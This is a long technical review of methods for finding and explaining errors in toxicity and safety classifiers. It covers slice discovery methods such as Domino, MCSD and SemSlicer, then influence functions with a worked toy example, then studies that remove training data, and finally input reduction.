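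P(group) × P(embedding | group) × P(label | group)^γ × P(verdict | group)^γ

The exponent γ sets how much weight the label and verdict have relative to the content. An algorithm alternates between assigning examples to groups and re-estimating the groups until the fit stops improving.

Suppose group A contains ordinary medication posts and group B contains mostly false positives about medication. The groups are equally large and γ is 1. A new post's content fits A well (0.5) and B less well (0.2). In A, 90% of posts are acceptable and the classifier flags 10%. In B, 95% are acceptable and the classifier flags 90%. If the new post is acceptable and the classifier flags it, A scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 and B scores 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.171, so Domino assigns the post to B. If the classifier passes the same post, A scores 0.405 and B scores 0.019, so Domino assigns it to A. Two posts with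 the same content can therefore end up in different groups because the classifier got one of them wrong. This is how Domino finds groups with many errors, but it also causes the main trap described below.

In the third step, Domino averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding is closest to the difference. For a group of misclassified bird photographs, the subtraction removes "bird", and the closest phrase may be something like "open sky".

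### How often Domino finds a known weak spot

Testing such methods requires classifiers whose weak spots are already known. Eyuboglu's team made 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, they used existing annotations to choose a subgroup and arranged the training data so that the classifier would do badly on it. They did this by making the subgroup rare, making another attribute correlate with the label, or adding wrong labels to the subgroup. They kept a setting only if accuracy on the subgroup was at least 10 points lower.

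Domino identified 36% of these planted slices, and earlier methods identified at most 23%. On photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

Domino was clearly better than its predecessors, but it still missed almost two thirds of the deliberately created weak groups. A search that finds nothing is therefore poor evidence that a classifier has no weak groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues, who developed Domino, warn that it could give users a false sense of security.

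The scoring also doesn't check whether the examples a method finds are representative of the planted slice. It takes the ten examples that the method places most confidently in a group and counts how many belong to the slice. A method can get full marks with ten examples from a slice of several hundred, even if the classifier is far more likely to get those ten wrong than the rest.

On photographs with a planted correlation, simply dividing the data into false positives, misses and the two kinds of correct verdict worked better than Domino's mixture model. A team that already separates its false positives and misses has this baseline. With trained image classifiers, CLIP embeddings beat the classifier's own internal activations by nearly 15 points, but the gap was much smaller for correlation slices. A plausible explanation is that a classifier that relies on a shortcut has to represent it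 somewhere, but may never have learned to represent a kind of input it rarely saw.

### Measuring coherence directly

In Domino's benchmark, a group counts as coherent only if it matches an existing annotation, so a method gets no credit for finding a real pattern that nobody annotated. Yu and colleagues propose manifold compactness, a measure that needs no annotations. They link every example to its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space, count the links between members of a group, and divide by the number of members. If a group has 50 members and 400 of their 500 links stay inside the group, its compactness is 8 out of a maximum of 10.

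The idea behind the measure is that realistic inputs occupy a thin, curved region of the embedding space (the manifold), so chains of near neighbours follow similarity better than straight-line distance does. In a test on photographs of celebrities, narrowing a group, for example from all blond people to blond men, always increased its compactness. Variance, a standard measure of spread, sometimes rose when it should have fallen.

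The search method MCSD selects the examples that maximise the total loss plus a constant times the number of links among the selected examples. On 886 settings from Domino's benchmark, the share of MCSD's top ten examples that belonged to the planted slice was 47% for correlation slices, 61% for rare slices and 61% for slices with noisy labels, compared with 36%, 53% and 52% for Domino. MCSD also scored higher on compactness, but this is weak evidence that it finds better slices because it optimises compactness directly.

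MCSD requires the user to choose the size of the slice in advance, and the error rate of the discovered slice depends heavily on that choice. The paper sets the size at 1% or 5% of the data. For photographs of blond people, where the classifier's overall accuracy was 76%, accuracy in the discovered slice was 19% at a size of 1%, 34% at 5% and 68% at 30%.

### From images to text

Most of this research concerns images, but the methods need little change for text. A language model supplies the embeddings, and the clustering works as before. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) adapts Domino's mixture model to text in a method called Edisa. Edisa replaces the label with the difference between the label and the classifier's score, so a harmful post scored 0.1 counts as a worse error than one scored 0.45. Domino needs the correct label to assign an example to a group, but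 Edisa can also assign unlabelled examples by summing over the possible labels, so a team can use it to find live traffic that resembles known errors.

Groups of text inputs are easier to describe because their words are available. Hua and colleagues check 38 features, including length, negation, foreign words and mentions of religion or nationality, and report those that are much more common in the weak group. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) describes PREMISE, a method that skips clustering and searches directly for combinations of words that separate wrong predictions from correct ones. It keeps a short list without near-duplicates. This suits errors tied to vocabulary, but it is less likely to help with sarcasm, because sarcastic inputs may have few words in common.

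Yu's group tried MCSD on CivilComments, a collection of public comments labelled for toxicity, with a classifier built on BERT, an early language model. The classifier was right on 61.2% of toxic comments overall, but only 25.2% of those in the slice MCSD found. For non-toxic comments, accuracy was 90.9% overall and 60.8% in the slice. Accuracy fell less in the slices Domino found, to 56.1% for toxic comments and 87.9% for non-toxic ones.

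To describe the slice of toxic comments, the researchers gave ChatGPT ten comments from it and ten from all toxic comments and asked for the main difference. According to ChatGPT's output, the slice contained detailed discussions that defended marginalised groups. After checking the comments, the researchers concluded that the classifier tends to miss toxic comments that speak very positively about minorities.

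That is an interesting lead, but the evidence for it is weak. The 25.2% applies only to the comments MCSD selected, and accuracy on all toxic comments that praise minorities could be much higher. Ten comments is also a very small sample, and one of those printed in the paper is an insult about a politician's IQ. Another begins by praising the Kingdom of Hawai'i as diverse and inclusive. The paper prints only the opening, so the rest may be toxic, but some of these "misses" may also be labeling errors.

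### Do discovered slices lead people to the right conclusion?

A team acts on a description such as "the classifier fails on posts about medication" rather than on a cluster of numbers. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can describe discovered slices correctly after looking at them. They showed 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning 12 slices each from a model that detects objects in photographs. Each slice had 20 images with the model's errors marked. Some slices came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. The participants did not know which was which.

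For each slice, the participant described a group of images on which the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza", which produced 180 hypotheses. The researchers then looked for images that fitted each description, whether or not the model had failed on them, and measured the model's accuracy on those images. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than on a general sample of images of the same object. They found enough images to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

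| Images shown | Correct hypotheses | Images (out of 20) that fitted the description |
|---|---|---|
| Domino slices | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot slices | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino evidently helps, but more than a quarter of the testable hypotheses it inspired were wrong, as were half of PlaneSpot's. People sometimes guess a real weakness without any clustering, since 35% of the testable hypotheses based on random errors were right.

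Descriptions that fitted a slice well were no more likely to be correct than others. For slices found by the two discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, 61% of all descriptions were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images. The three participants who described each slice also often disagreed. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and each gave a different description for 30%.

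The study was small and used photographs of everyday objects. These are easier to describe than arguments or veiled threats, so I don't expect text to be easier to work with.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that a neat description of a group can still be wrong because the methods look for errors, so they may return the members on which the model failed and leave out those on which it succeeded.

### The incomplete slice

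Suppose, for example, that a classifier errs on 8% of 1,000 posts. A slice discovery method returns a group of 60 posts with an error rate of 40%, and everyone who reads them agrees they are about medication. But the dataset contains 300 posts about medication, and the classifier errs on only 10% of those.

| Posts | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication, in the discovered group | 60 | 24 | 40% |
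| Medication, not in the group | 240 | 6 | 2.5% |
| All medication posts | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| All other posts | 700 | 50 | 7.1% |
| Whole dataset | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

The method put 24 of the 30 medication posts that the classifier got wrong in the group and left out most of those it got right. The reported gap between the group and the average is 32 points, while the gap between medication and other topics is about 3 points. A 3-point gap would appear by chance roughly one time in eight even if the topic made no difference.

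A team that trusted the 40% figure might order a thousand new medication posts. If medication posts had the same error rate as the others, they would contain 21 errors instead of 30, so matching that rate would remove at most about nine of the 80 errors.

The 60 posts may still have something in common that the description missed. Perhaps most of them ask about doses, and the classifier fails on questions about doses. The team should then write this narrower description and test it the same way, by finding every post that fits it.

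### Collecting every input that fits

Keyword searches can miss posts that fit a description but don't contain the keywords. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who suspects that a toxicity classifier often misjudges comments related to Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" misses a comment about religious politics in Turkey. The paper's tool, SemSlicer, uses language models to search by meaning instead.

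SemSlicer turns the user's description of a group of texts into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the text related to Muslims?", which a person or a model can refine. In the more accurate settings, a strong language model answers the question for eight sample texts, and the answered texts become examples in the prompt. A smaller, cheaper model then answers the question for every text in the user's dataset. Neither model receives the classifier's output, so SemSlicer cannot favour texts on which the classifier failed.

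The researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 groups from four datasets, all with known members. In its best fully automatic setting, SemSlicer identified the members of these groups with an average F1 score of 72%, which rose to 76% when a person helped write the question. Collecting one group from 6,000 comments cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for paid annotators.

SemSlicer's automatic setting averaged 85% on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences about hate speech, but 57% on the real comments in CivilComments, and only 30% for comments about men. Some of the apparent mistakes came from gaps in the original annotations. When the researchers read 40 comments that the annotations counted as wrongly included, they judged that 24 did belong.

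Including texts that don't belong in a weak group usually makes the classifier look more accurate on that group than it is. If the classifier errs on 30% of a group and 8% of everything else, and half of the collected texts don't belong, the measured error rate will be 19%. Even so, SemSlicer detected all seven groups on which the classifiers were significantly less accurate than average. It also wrongly flagged one group, comments on gay people in HateCheck. The classifier's accuracy on that group was 70.6%, slightly above average, but it was 63.8% on the texts SemSlicer collected. Those texts may have included sentences about trans people, on which the classifier was only 53.3% accurate.

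A team can catch such problems by reading a few dozen of the texts the tool included and a few dozen it left out. Reading them may also show that the description was wrong. A researcher using SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "she". The researcher had wanted texts about unequal power between men and women, and a second search with that description worked much better.

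### Testing many groups

The more groups a team tests, the more false alarms it will get. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an ordinary group as weak, testing 26 ordinary groups will produce 1.3 false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 26 groups would be flagged only if its p-value were below 0.19%.

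This correction works when the team lists its groups before looking at the results. Slice discovery methods consider an enormous number of possible groups and report the worst, so no one can say how many tests to correct for. The team can solve this by using a second labelled sample that it didn't search. It searches the first sample, writes descriptions of a few groups, then finds every input in the second sample that matches each description and measures the classifier's error rate on those inputs. If it tests ten descriptions this way, it needs to correct for only ten tests.

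A second sample does not by itself prevent incomplete slices. Domino uses the label and the classifier's verdict to assign examples to groups, so a team that applies Domino's groups to new data will again pick out failing posts. The team must instead settle on a written description of the group and collect new examples that match it without using the verdicts.

A second sample may contain too few posts from a small group to measure its error rate reliably. If a group makes up 1% of traffic, a sample of 1,500 posts will contain about 15 posts from it. Three errors among them would be a rate of 20%, but a classifier with an ordinary error rate of 8% would make three or more errors in 15 posts about 11% of the time. Instead of labelling a much larger random sample, the team can use a tool like SemSlicer to find posts in the group from unlabelled traffic, then label only a random selection of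 them. About a hundred would usually be enough to distinguish an error rate of 20% from one of 8%.

### Use on toxicity and guardrail models

Few studies published in 2025 and 2026 apply slice discovery to toxicity or content moderation. The work on guardrails mostly addresses related problems. The CivilComments experiment by Yu's group is one of the few direct applications.

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) also uses toxicity data. A program proposes examples that may belong to a slice, a person confirms or rejects them, and the program learns from the answers. For a slice called "disagree", it reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labelled examples out of 12,504. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how common the slice is, since a program that always answers "no" would be 80% accurate if a fifth of the comments belonged to the slice.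 The researchers also defined the slices in advance, so the experiment shows how many labels a program needs to learn a known group, not whether it can find an unknown one. The program needed only a few hundred labels for groups with a shared vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians. "Disagree" and "sad" were harder, which suggests that groups defined by tone will be difficult for these methods.

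*Poly-Guard* (2025) found large differences in guardrail performance between risk categories, but it defined those categories in advance. *CorrectGuard* (2026) predicts whether a guardrail's verdict on a single prompt is correct, without looking for groups. Recent methods for finding unknown groups still tend to use images, so their published success rates are at best a rough guide for a team applying them to its own safety classifier.

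### What a confirmed slice leaves unexplained

Suppose the team confirms on fresh data that its classifier flags 20% of harmless questions about medication doses and 5% of other harmless posts. As with an error type sorted by hand, the team now knows where the classifier fails but not why. Domino's benchmark creates groups with low accuracy in three different ways, so low accuracy alone doesn't identify the cause.

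The description of a slice does not establish the cause of the errors either. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) compares the medical reports of misclassified images with those of correctly classified images from the same class, and treats words that are more common in the reports of misclassified images as signs of possible causes. As with counting alarming words by hand, the cause may instead be something that accompanies the words, such as the length of the report.

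Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that most descriptions come from a separate language model with no access to the classifier's reasoning. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first score a list of named concepts and then use only those scores to reach a verdict. Such a moderation model might score "threat", "quotation" and "joke". CB-SLICE changes one concept score at a time to find which affect the verdict most, groups the errors by their scores on those concepts, and names the concepts that define each group. If the model flags news reports that quote threats, and raising the "quotation" score reverses the verdict, the model's failure to recognise quotations is a good explanation of the error.

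This bases the description on the model's computation, but it requires a classifier built in this way and, usually, training examples labelled for every concept. It also doesn't explain why the model fails to recognise quotations.

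## Tracing an error back to training examples

A weak slice may come from wrong labels or missing coverage in the training data, so it makes sense to trace a wrong verdict back to the training examples that produced it. An influence function estimates, without retraining the classifier, how the loss on a test input would change if the developers removed or reweighted one training example. It is good at finding scattered labelling mistakes, but it is less reliable in large networks and cannot identify examples that are missing from the training data.

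### How the influence function works

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted the method from a branch of statistics that studies how sensitive results are to individual data points. Training chooses the parameters θ, the classifier's adjustable numbers, that minimise the average loss over n training examples. If the developers give one example, z, a small extra weight ε, the best parameters shift by a small amount Δ, which takes four steps to work out.

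1. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss on z rises as each parameter increases. At the original minimum, the gradients of all the training examples average to zero.
2. At the new minimum, the average gradient plus ε∇L(z) must equal zero.
3. For a small shift, the average gradient at the new parameters is roughly HΔ. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.
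4. So HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z).

The loss on a test input changes by its own gradient multiplied by this shift. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on the test input:

influence of z = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The two minus signs cancel:

change in test loss if z is removed ≈ (1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

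A negative result means that removing z would lower the test loss, so z contributed to the error.

The gradient of z describes how strongly z pushes the parameters and in which direction. It is large when the classifier fits z badly, which is why mislabelled examples often get high scores. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the parameters. For the same push, the parameters move much less in a direction that would raise the loss on many other training examples than in one that would affect few of them. The test gradient measures how much this change affects the loss on the test input.

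### A worked example

Suppose a toy classifier counts how many times a message uses the word "shoot" and ignores everything else. If the count is x, it predicts a probability of harm of σ(θx), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The training set has ten messages. Four are real threats and five are harmless messages about photography, and each of these nine uses the word once. The tenth is a harmless question about portraits that uses the word twice and that an annotator mislabeled as harmful.

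Training gives θ = 0.154. The classifier then assigns a 54% probability of harm to a new harmless message that mentions a photo shoot once, so it flags the message at a threshold of 50%.

The gradient for each message is (predicted probability − label) × x, where the label is 1 for harmful and 0 for acceptable. For the mislabelled question this is (0.577 − 1) × 2 = −0.847, and for the new message it is 0.539. The Hessian is the average of p(1 − p)x² over the ten training messages, where p is the predicted probability, and comes to 0.321. The estimated effect of removing the mislabelled question is therefore:

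(1/10) × 0.539 × (1/0.321) × (−0.847) = −0.142

In a model this small, it is easy to remove the question, retrain and compare.

| | Before removal | Influence estimate | Actual retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.154 | −0.109 | −0.223 |
| Probability of harm for the new message | 54% | 47% | 44% |
| Change in its loss | | −0.142 | −0.186 |

The estimate correctly predicts that the classifier will stop flagging the message, but it understates the change, mainly because the Hessian still includes the curvature from the removed question. With a Hessian computed from the other nine messages, the estimated shift in θ is −0.379, and the actual shift is −0.378.

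The other nine messages also have scores. Removing any one of the real threats would lower the new message's loss by an estimated 0.077, and removing any one of the correctly labelled harmless messages would raise it by 0.090. The mislabelled question ranks first among the messages that contributed to the error, but the next four are correctly labelled threats. Apart from rounding, the ten estimates add up to zero, as they do whenever training has reached the minimum of the average loss. So some examples will nearly always appear to have contributed to an error, even if every label is right.

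### Cheaper substitutes

A classifier with a million parameters has a million-by-million Hessian, which is far too large to invert. Koh and Liang avoid inverting it by approximating the product H⁻¹∇L(test) directly, once for each test error, and then multiplying the result by the gradient of every training example. This method is still slow for large models, so researchers often use simpler scores.

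The gradient product leaves out the Hessian and multiplies the two gradients directly. It is high when a training step that lowers the loss on z would also lower the loss on the test input. A version called TracIn adds up these products over copies of the model saved during training. A nearest-neighbour score compares the embeddings of the two inputs and ignores their labels. Ranking by training loss is simpler still. It measures only how badly the classifier fits each training example, so it produces the same list whatever error the team is investigating.

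In the toy classifier, the Hessian is a single positive number, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking. With more parameters, leaving it out can change the sign of a score. Koh and Liang showed this with a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. For one test image of a 7, many of the harmful training images were 7s that the model treated as very different from the test image, but the version without the Hessian scored every training 7 as helpful and every 1 as harmful.

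### Finding wrong labels in spam data

Koh and Liang also tested whether influence could help people find labelling mistakes. They took 4,147 training emails from a collection of Enron employees' mail, flipped the spam label on a random 10% of them, and trained a logistic regression on the words in each email. They then ranked the emails by self-influence, which estimates how much the loss on an email would rise if that email were missing from the training set. A high value means the classifier fits the email's label mainly because it trained on that email. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes this as a sign that the model is adjusting too much to fit one example.

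The researchers simulated a reviewer who worked down the list and corrected every flipped label. Other simulated reviewers checked the emails with the highest training loss first or in random order. Over 40 repetitions, each with different flipped labels, the reviewer using the influence ranking found the flipped labels with the fewest checks and restored the most accuracy on test emails.

Self-influence is good evidence for randomly flipped labels, which stand out because they contradict the correctly labelled emails around them. Like confident learning, it tends to miss consistent mistakes, because wrongly labelled examples of the same kind support each other.

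Results also depend on the data. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), the ten most harmful training examples for one misclassified handwritten digit all had flipped labels, compared with three of the ten for one misclassified chest X-ray. The paper treats the X-ray result as better than chance, but 20% of the training labels were flipped, so ten randomly chosen examples would include three or more flipped labels about a third of the time.

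### Finding veiled toxicity from a few examples

*Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2020) applied these scores to a safety classifier to repair its misses on veiled toxicity, meaning posts that demean a group without using openly abusive words. Many of these posts are jokes that depend on a stereotype.

The classifier was Perspective API, a toxicity detector made by Google and its sister company Jigsaw. Its training data are private, so the researchers trained a substitute. They took posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, in which people had judged whether each post was offensive and to whom, and replaced those judgments with Perspective's verdicts. A BERT model trained on these verdicts learned to imitate Perspective. Its 12,000 training posts comprised:

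- 2,000 openly offensive posts, labelled toxic
- 8,000 harmless posts, labelled non-toxic
- 2,000 veiled offensive posts, wrongly labelled non-toxic because Perspective had missed them

On separate test posts, the model caught 97.2% of the open offences but only 1.2% of the veiled ones. It correctly passed 99.6% of the harmless posts.

The researchers then used 100 other veiled posts as probes. For each probe, they scored how strongly every training post supported the wrong "non-toxic" verdict, then averaged the rankings across probes. A useful score should rank the 2,000 mislabelled posts near the top. The table shows how many of them each method found.

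| Ranking method | Mislabelled posts in the top 500 | In the top 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 100 | 400 |
| Nearest neighbours | 162 | 570 |
| Training loss | 267 | 775 |
| Influence function | 259 | 806 |
| Gradient product | 290 | 961 |

With only 20 probes, the gradient product found almost the same numbers, so a team could start from a small collection of user reports. It did better than both the influence function and training loss. The influence function was barely better than training loss, which is disappointing because it takes much more computation and training loss needs no probes.

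Finally, they retrained the model after changing labels near the top of each list. In one version, they simulated a reviewer by correcting only the labels that the human judgments contradicted. In another, they flipped all 2,000 labels without checking them. The table gives the results for the gradient product.

| Training labels | Veiled offences caught | Open offences caught | Harmless posts flagged |
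|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2% | 97.2% | 0.4% |
| Top 2,000 reviewed and corrected | 37.5% | 98.0% | 2.4% |
| Top 2,000 all flipped | 51.1% | 99.5% | 12.4% |
| Every label correct | 76.0% | 98.2% | 5.2% |

Flipping everything caught more veiled posts, but it mislabeled about 1,040 harmless posts as toxic and raised the false positive rate to 12.4%. That would be a poor trade for most services, so the review is worth doing.

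In the last row, correcting the wrong labels removed the misses on posts outside the training set, which confirms that wrong labels caused most of the misses. However, the researchers had introduced those labels themselves by using Perspective's verdicts as labels. They also repaired a model that imitated Perspective rather than Perspective itself, whose training data may have had different faults. The better rankings seem to have helped mainly by exposing more wrong labels. After review, the model caught 16.9% of veiled posts with the nearest-neighbour list, 26.7% with training loss and 28.0% with the influence function, and the number of labels corrected rose in the same order.

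*INFFEED* (Banerjee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) finds the training examples with the most influence on a post and relabels the post by a vote among their labels. On the hate speech dataset HateXplain, this raised a BERT model's average F1 score across three classes from 0.622 to 0.653. The gain is modest but takes little human work. However, if annotators misread a whole type of post in the same way, the wrong label is likely to win the vote.

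### Why the scores can mislead

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Logistic regression with a small penalty on large parameters meets these conditions, but deep networks usually don't. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared estimates with actual retraining on a small dataset of flower measurements. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 with a penalty on large parameters and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it. All of these networks are far smaller than a modern guardrail.

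The estimates may be wrong partly because the quantity they estimate is unstable. Basu and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, retraining without an example could give noisy results. Two training runs on the same data can produce different parameters, and the difference may be larger than the effect of one example. *f-INE* (2025) treats influence as a statistical hypothesis test to account for this randomness. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the cause of the fragility still unclear.

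These problems are less serious for a linear activation probe, which is a logistic regression on fixed activations. Influence scores should work well for the examples used to train the probe, but they won't reveal faults in the data used to train the underlying language model.

Influence scores are also noisy when the training and test examples belong to different classes. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023) calculated gradient products between correctly labelled film reviews in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*. The product was almost always positive for two reviews of the same class. For a positive and a negative review, it was usually close to zero, and otherwise about equally likely to be positive or negative. Averaging a training example's influence over a mixture of harmful and acceptable test inputs will therefore add a lot of noise to the score.

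Nguyen and colleagues instead calculate each example's average influence on trusted examples from each class separately, and keep the lowest average. If an annotator marked a harmless post as harmful, the post will conflict strongly with trusted harmless posts. The lowest average preserves that conflict, which a pooled average might hide. In tests with randomly changed labels, this method found more of the errors and gave more stable results for most scores, without extra computation. It did not help a version of the gradient product that ignores the size of the gradients, since mislabelled examples tend to have large gradients.

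Single-example scores can miss a problem that many examples share. If a vendor supplied 200 near-copies of one mislabelled message, removing one would change almost nothing because the other 199 would remain. Each copy could therefore rank low even though the group caused the error. For test loss, the estimated influence of a group is the sum of its members' scores, so a team can add up the scores by vendor, annotator or template.

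*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested such sums with logistic regression on five datasets, removing groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training data. The estimates ranked the groups well, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually understated the effect, as in the toy example. The paper also showed mathematically that good rankings are not guaranteed. In another dataset, the number of examples a crowdworker had written did not correlate with that person's influence on the model, so a team should not assume that the busiest annotator caused the problem.

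Influential examples may also merely resemble the error. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and ranked them all by their influence on other unsafe examples. They scored each method on how well it ranked the unsafe ones first, with 1 for a perfect ranking. When they added safe refusals of harmful requests to the harmless data, the score for an influence function on a one-billion-parameter language model fell from 0.609 to 0.334. The method had failed to separate refusals from the unsafe answers they resembled. WildGuard, which only classifies the text, scored 0.827 without the refusals and 0.817 with them. A team that deleted the top-ranked examples could therefore delete ones that teach a model to refuse.

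Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested this more directly in *Under the Influence* (November 2026). They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to see whether those sentences had taught it. On average, influence functions found relevant sentences, but these did not always contain the pattern or fact. People still need to read the top-ranked examples before deciding what they have in common.

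### Removing the examples that rank highest

If influential examples cause an unwanted behaviour, removing them and retraining should reduce it. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested this in *IF-GUIDE* with a language model that sometimes writes toxic text. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages, ranked the training examples by their influence on a set of toxic completions, removed the highest-ranked ones and trained a new model from scratch.

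Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the data reduced toxicity by 33% but also made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text. This is a poor result for a method meant to find the responsible examples.

Coalson and colleagues attribute it partly to ordinary words. A document can rank highly because it contains common words and punctuation that also appear in toxic text, and one score for a long document hides the few toxic words in it. They made four changes:

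1. They subtracted each example's influence on non-toxic completions from its influence on toxic ones, which cancels much of what the two have in common.
2. They scored individual tokens instead of whole documents.
3. They started with documents that had many high-scoring tokens, and selected those tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the training text.
4. They kept the selected tokens in the data but changed the training objective to penalise the model for predicting them.

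The researchers then gave each model a set of prompts and generated 25 completions per prompt. The share of prompts with at least one toxic completion fell from 56.0% to 5.4% for the small model. Removing documents flagged by a toxicity classifier lowered it only to 30.4%. The method reduced performance more in a model with a billion parameters, whose accuracy on a word-prediction test dropped from 50.9% to 46.4%.

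The remedy clearly reduces toxicity, but it is weaker evidence that the new scores identify the right text, because it changes both the scores and the training objective. Penalising a model for toxic words is a much stronger intervention than deleting them. The same toxicity classifier also selected the toxic completions used for scoring and evaluated the final results. A different classifier, designed for implicit toxicity, still measured a large reduction in the billion-parameter model, from 56.3% of prompts to 23.0%.

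Plain removal has worked better in fine-tuning. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used gradient products to compare 939,343 fine-tuning examples with a set of unsafe responses, and removed the 20% most similar to them. The study then attacked the fine-tuned models with text designed to make them answer harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 37% of the time on a Qwen model, compared with 47.7% after training on all the data and 47.3% after a language model had chosen which 20% to remove. Llama and Olmo models improved by 8 and 7 percentage points. This result is compatible with that of Coalson and colleagues, because the two studies removed data from different stages of training and measured different behaviour.

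The removed examples included a disproportionate number of maths solutions that contained error messages from computer code. Reddy and colleagues call this pattern only suggestive and propose removing just those solutions and retraining. That is the right next step, because removing a fifth of the data can't show which property of the removed data mattered.

Most recent work of this kind deals with what language models write. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), for example, traces a model's refusals to pairs of training examples. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) examines a safety probe, but it divides the probe's score among its input activations rather than tracing the score to training data. Han and Tsvetkov's experiment is still the most direct guide to tracing a safety classifier's errors, but it used a small model with a known fault.

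### Errors with no guilty example

Influence functions can only rank examples that are in the training set. If an error comes from missing data, they will still rank some examples highest, even though none of those examples caused it.

Koh and Liang created such a case with a model that used the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, so three of the four remaining children had returned. The model trained on this data misclassified many children in the test set.

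For one of these errors, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The three who had returned pushed the model towards the wrong answer, and the fourth pushed it towards the right one. Looking at the model's parameters would have been less helpful, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one that marked a patient as a child.

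All four children's records were accurate, and deleting the three that contributed to the error would have left the model with only one child to learn from. The 20 missing records caused the error, but they could not appear in any ranking. The scores still showed which examples the model had relied on in their absence, and a reader who saw four children at the top of a list of 20,000 patients could guess that the model needed more of them.

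Guessing an error's cause from the most influential training examples is harder when the training set has nothing similar to the error. Suppose a classifier misses a threat in Portuguese and was never trained on Portuguese. The most influential examples might be harmless Spanish messages, or short English ones that share a few word fragments with the threat. Their labels would be correct, and removing them would not teach the classifier any Portuguese.

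A shortcut can also produce a list of correctly labelled examples. In the toy classifier, the four real threats contributed to the false alarm only because they used the word "shoot", which was all the classifier could detect. If the top-ranked examples have wrong labels, a team can correct the labels, retrain and check whether related errors disappear. If the labels are right, the team still has to find out which features of the input caused the wrong verdict.

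## Reading what the classifier responds to

A team can look for the features behind a wrong verdict by deleting words and watching how the score changes, or by examining the classifier's weights and activations. Both methods are good at finding candidates, but neither proves that a candidate caused the error, because several overlapping features often support the same verdict.

### Deleting words until the verdict changes

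Input reduction works on one flagged text at a time. A program tests deleting each word, removes the one whose removal lowers the classifier's score least, and repeats this until the next removal would take the score below a chosen level. The remaining words are called key tokens. The following invented example uses a photographer's message and a stopping level of 0.8.

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
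| Can I shoot your portrait on Friday? | 0.91 |
| Can I shoot your on Friday? | 0.95 |
| I shoot your Friday | 0.94 |
| shoot your | 0.90 |
| shoot | 0.84 |
| (nothing) | 0.03 |

The classifier still flags the message when "shoot" is the only word left. "Portrait", which should have indicated that the message was harmless, was removed first because deleting it raised the score. But "shoot" may not be necessary for the flag. The classifier might also flag "Can I take your portrait on Friday?" because it reacts to strangers proposing to meet, and then adding harmless examples containing "shoot" would not fix the error.

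*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI used this method on its moderation model. The model had classified the phrase "all immigrants." on its own as hate. Of the 21 training examples containing the phrase, 17 were hateful, so the phrase alone predicted the label 81% of the time. To find other phrases like it, the researchers shortened the training texts until the model's score fell below 0.8. The average length fell from 722.3 characters to 15.9.

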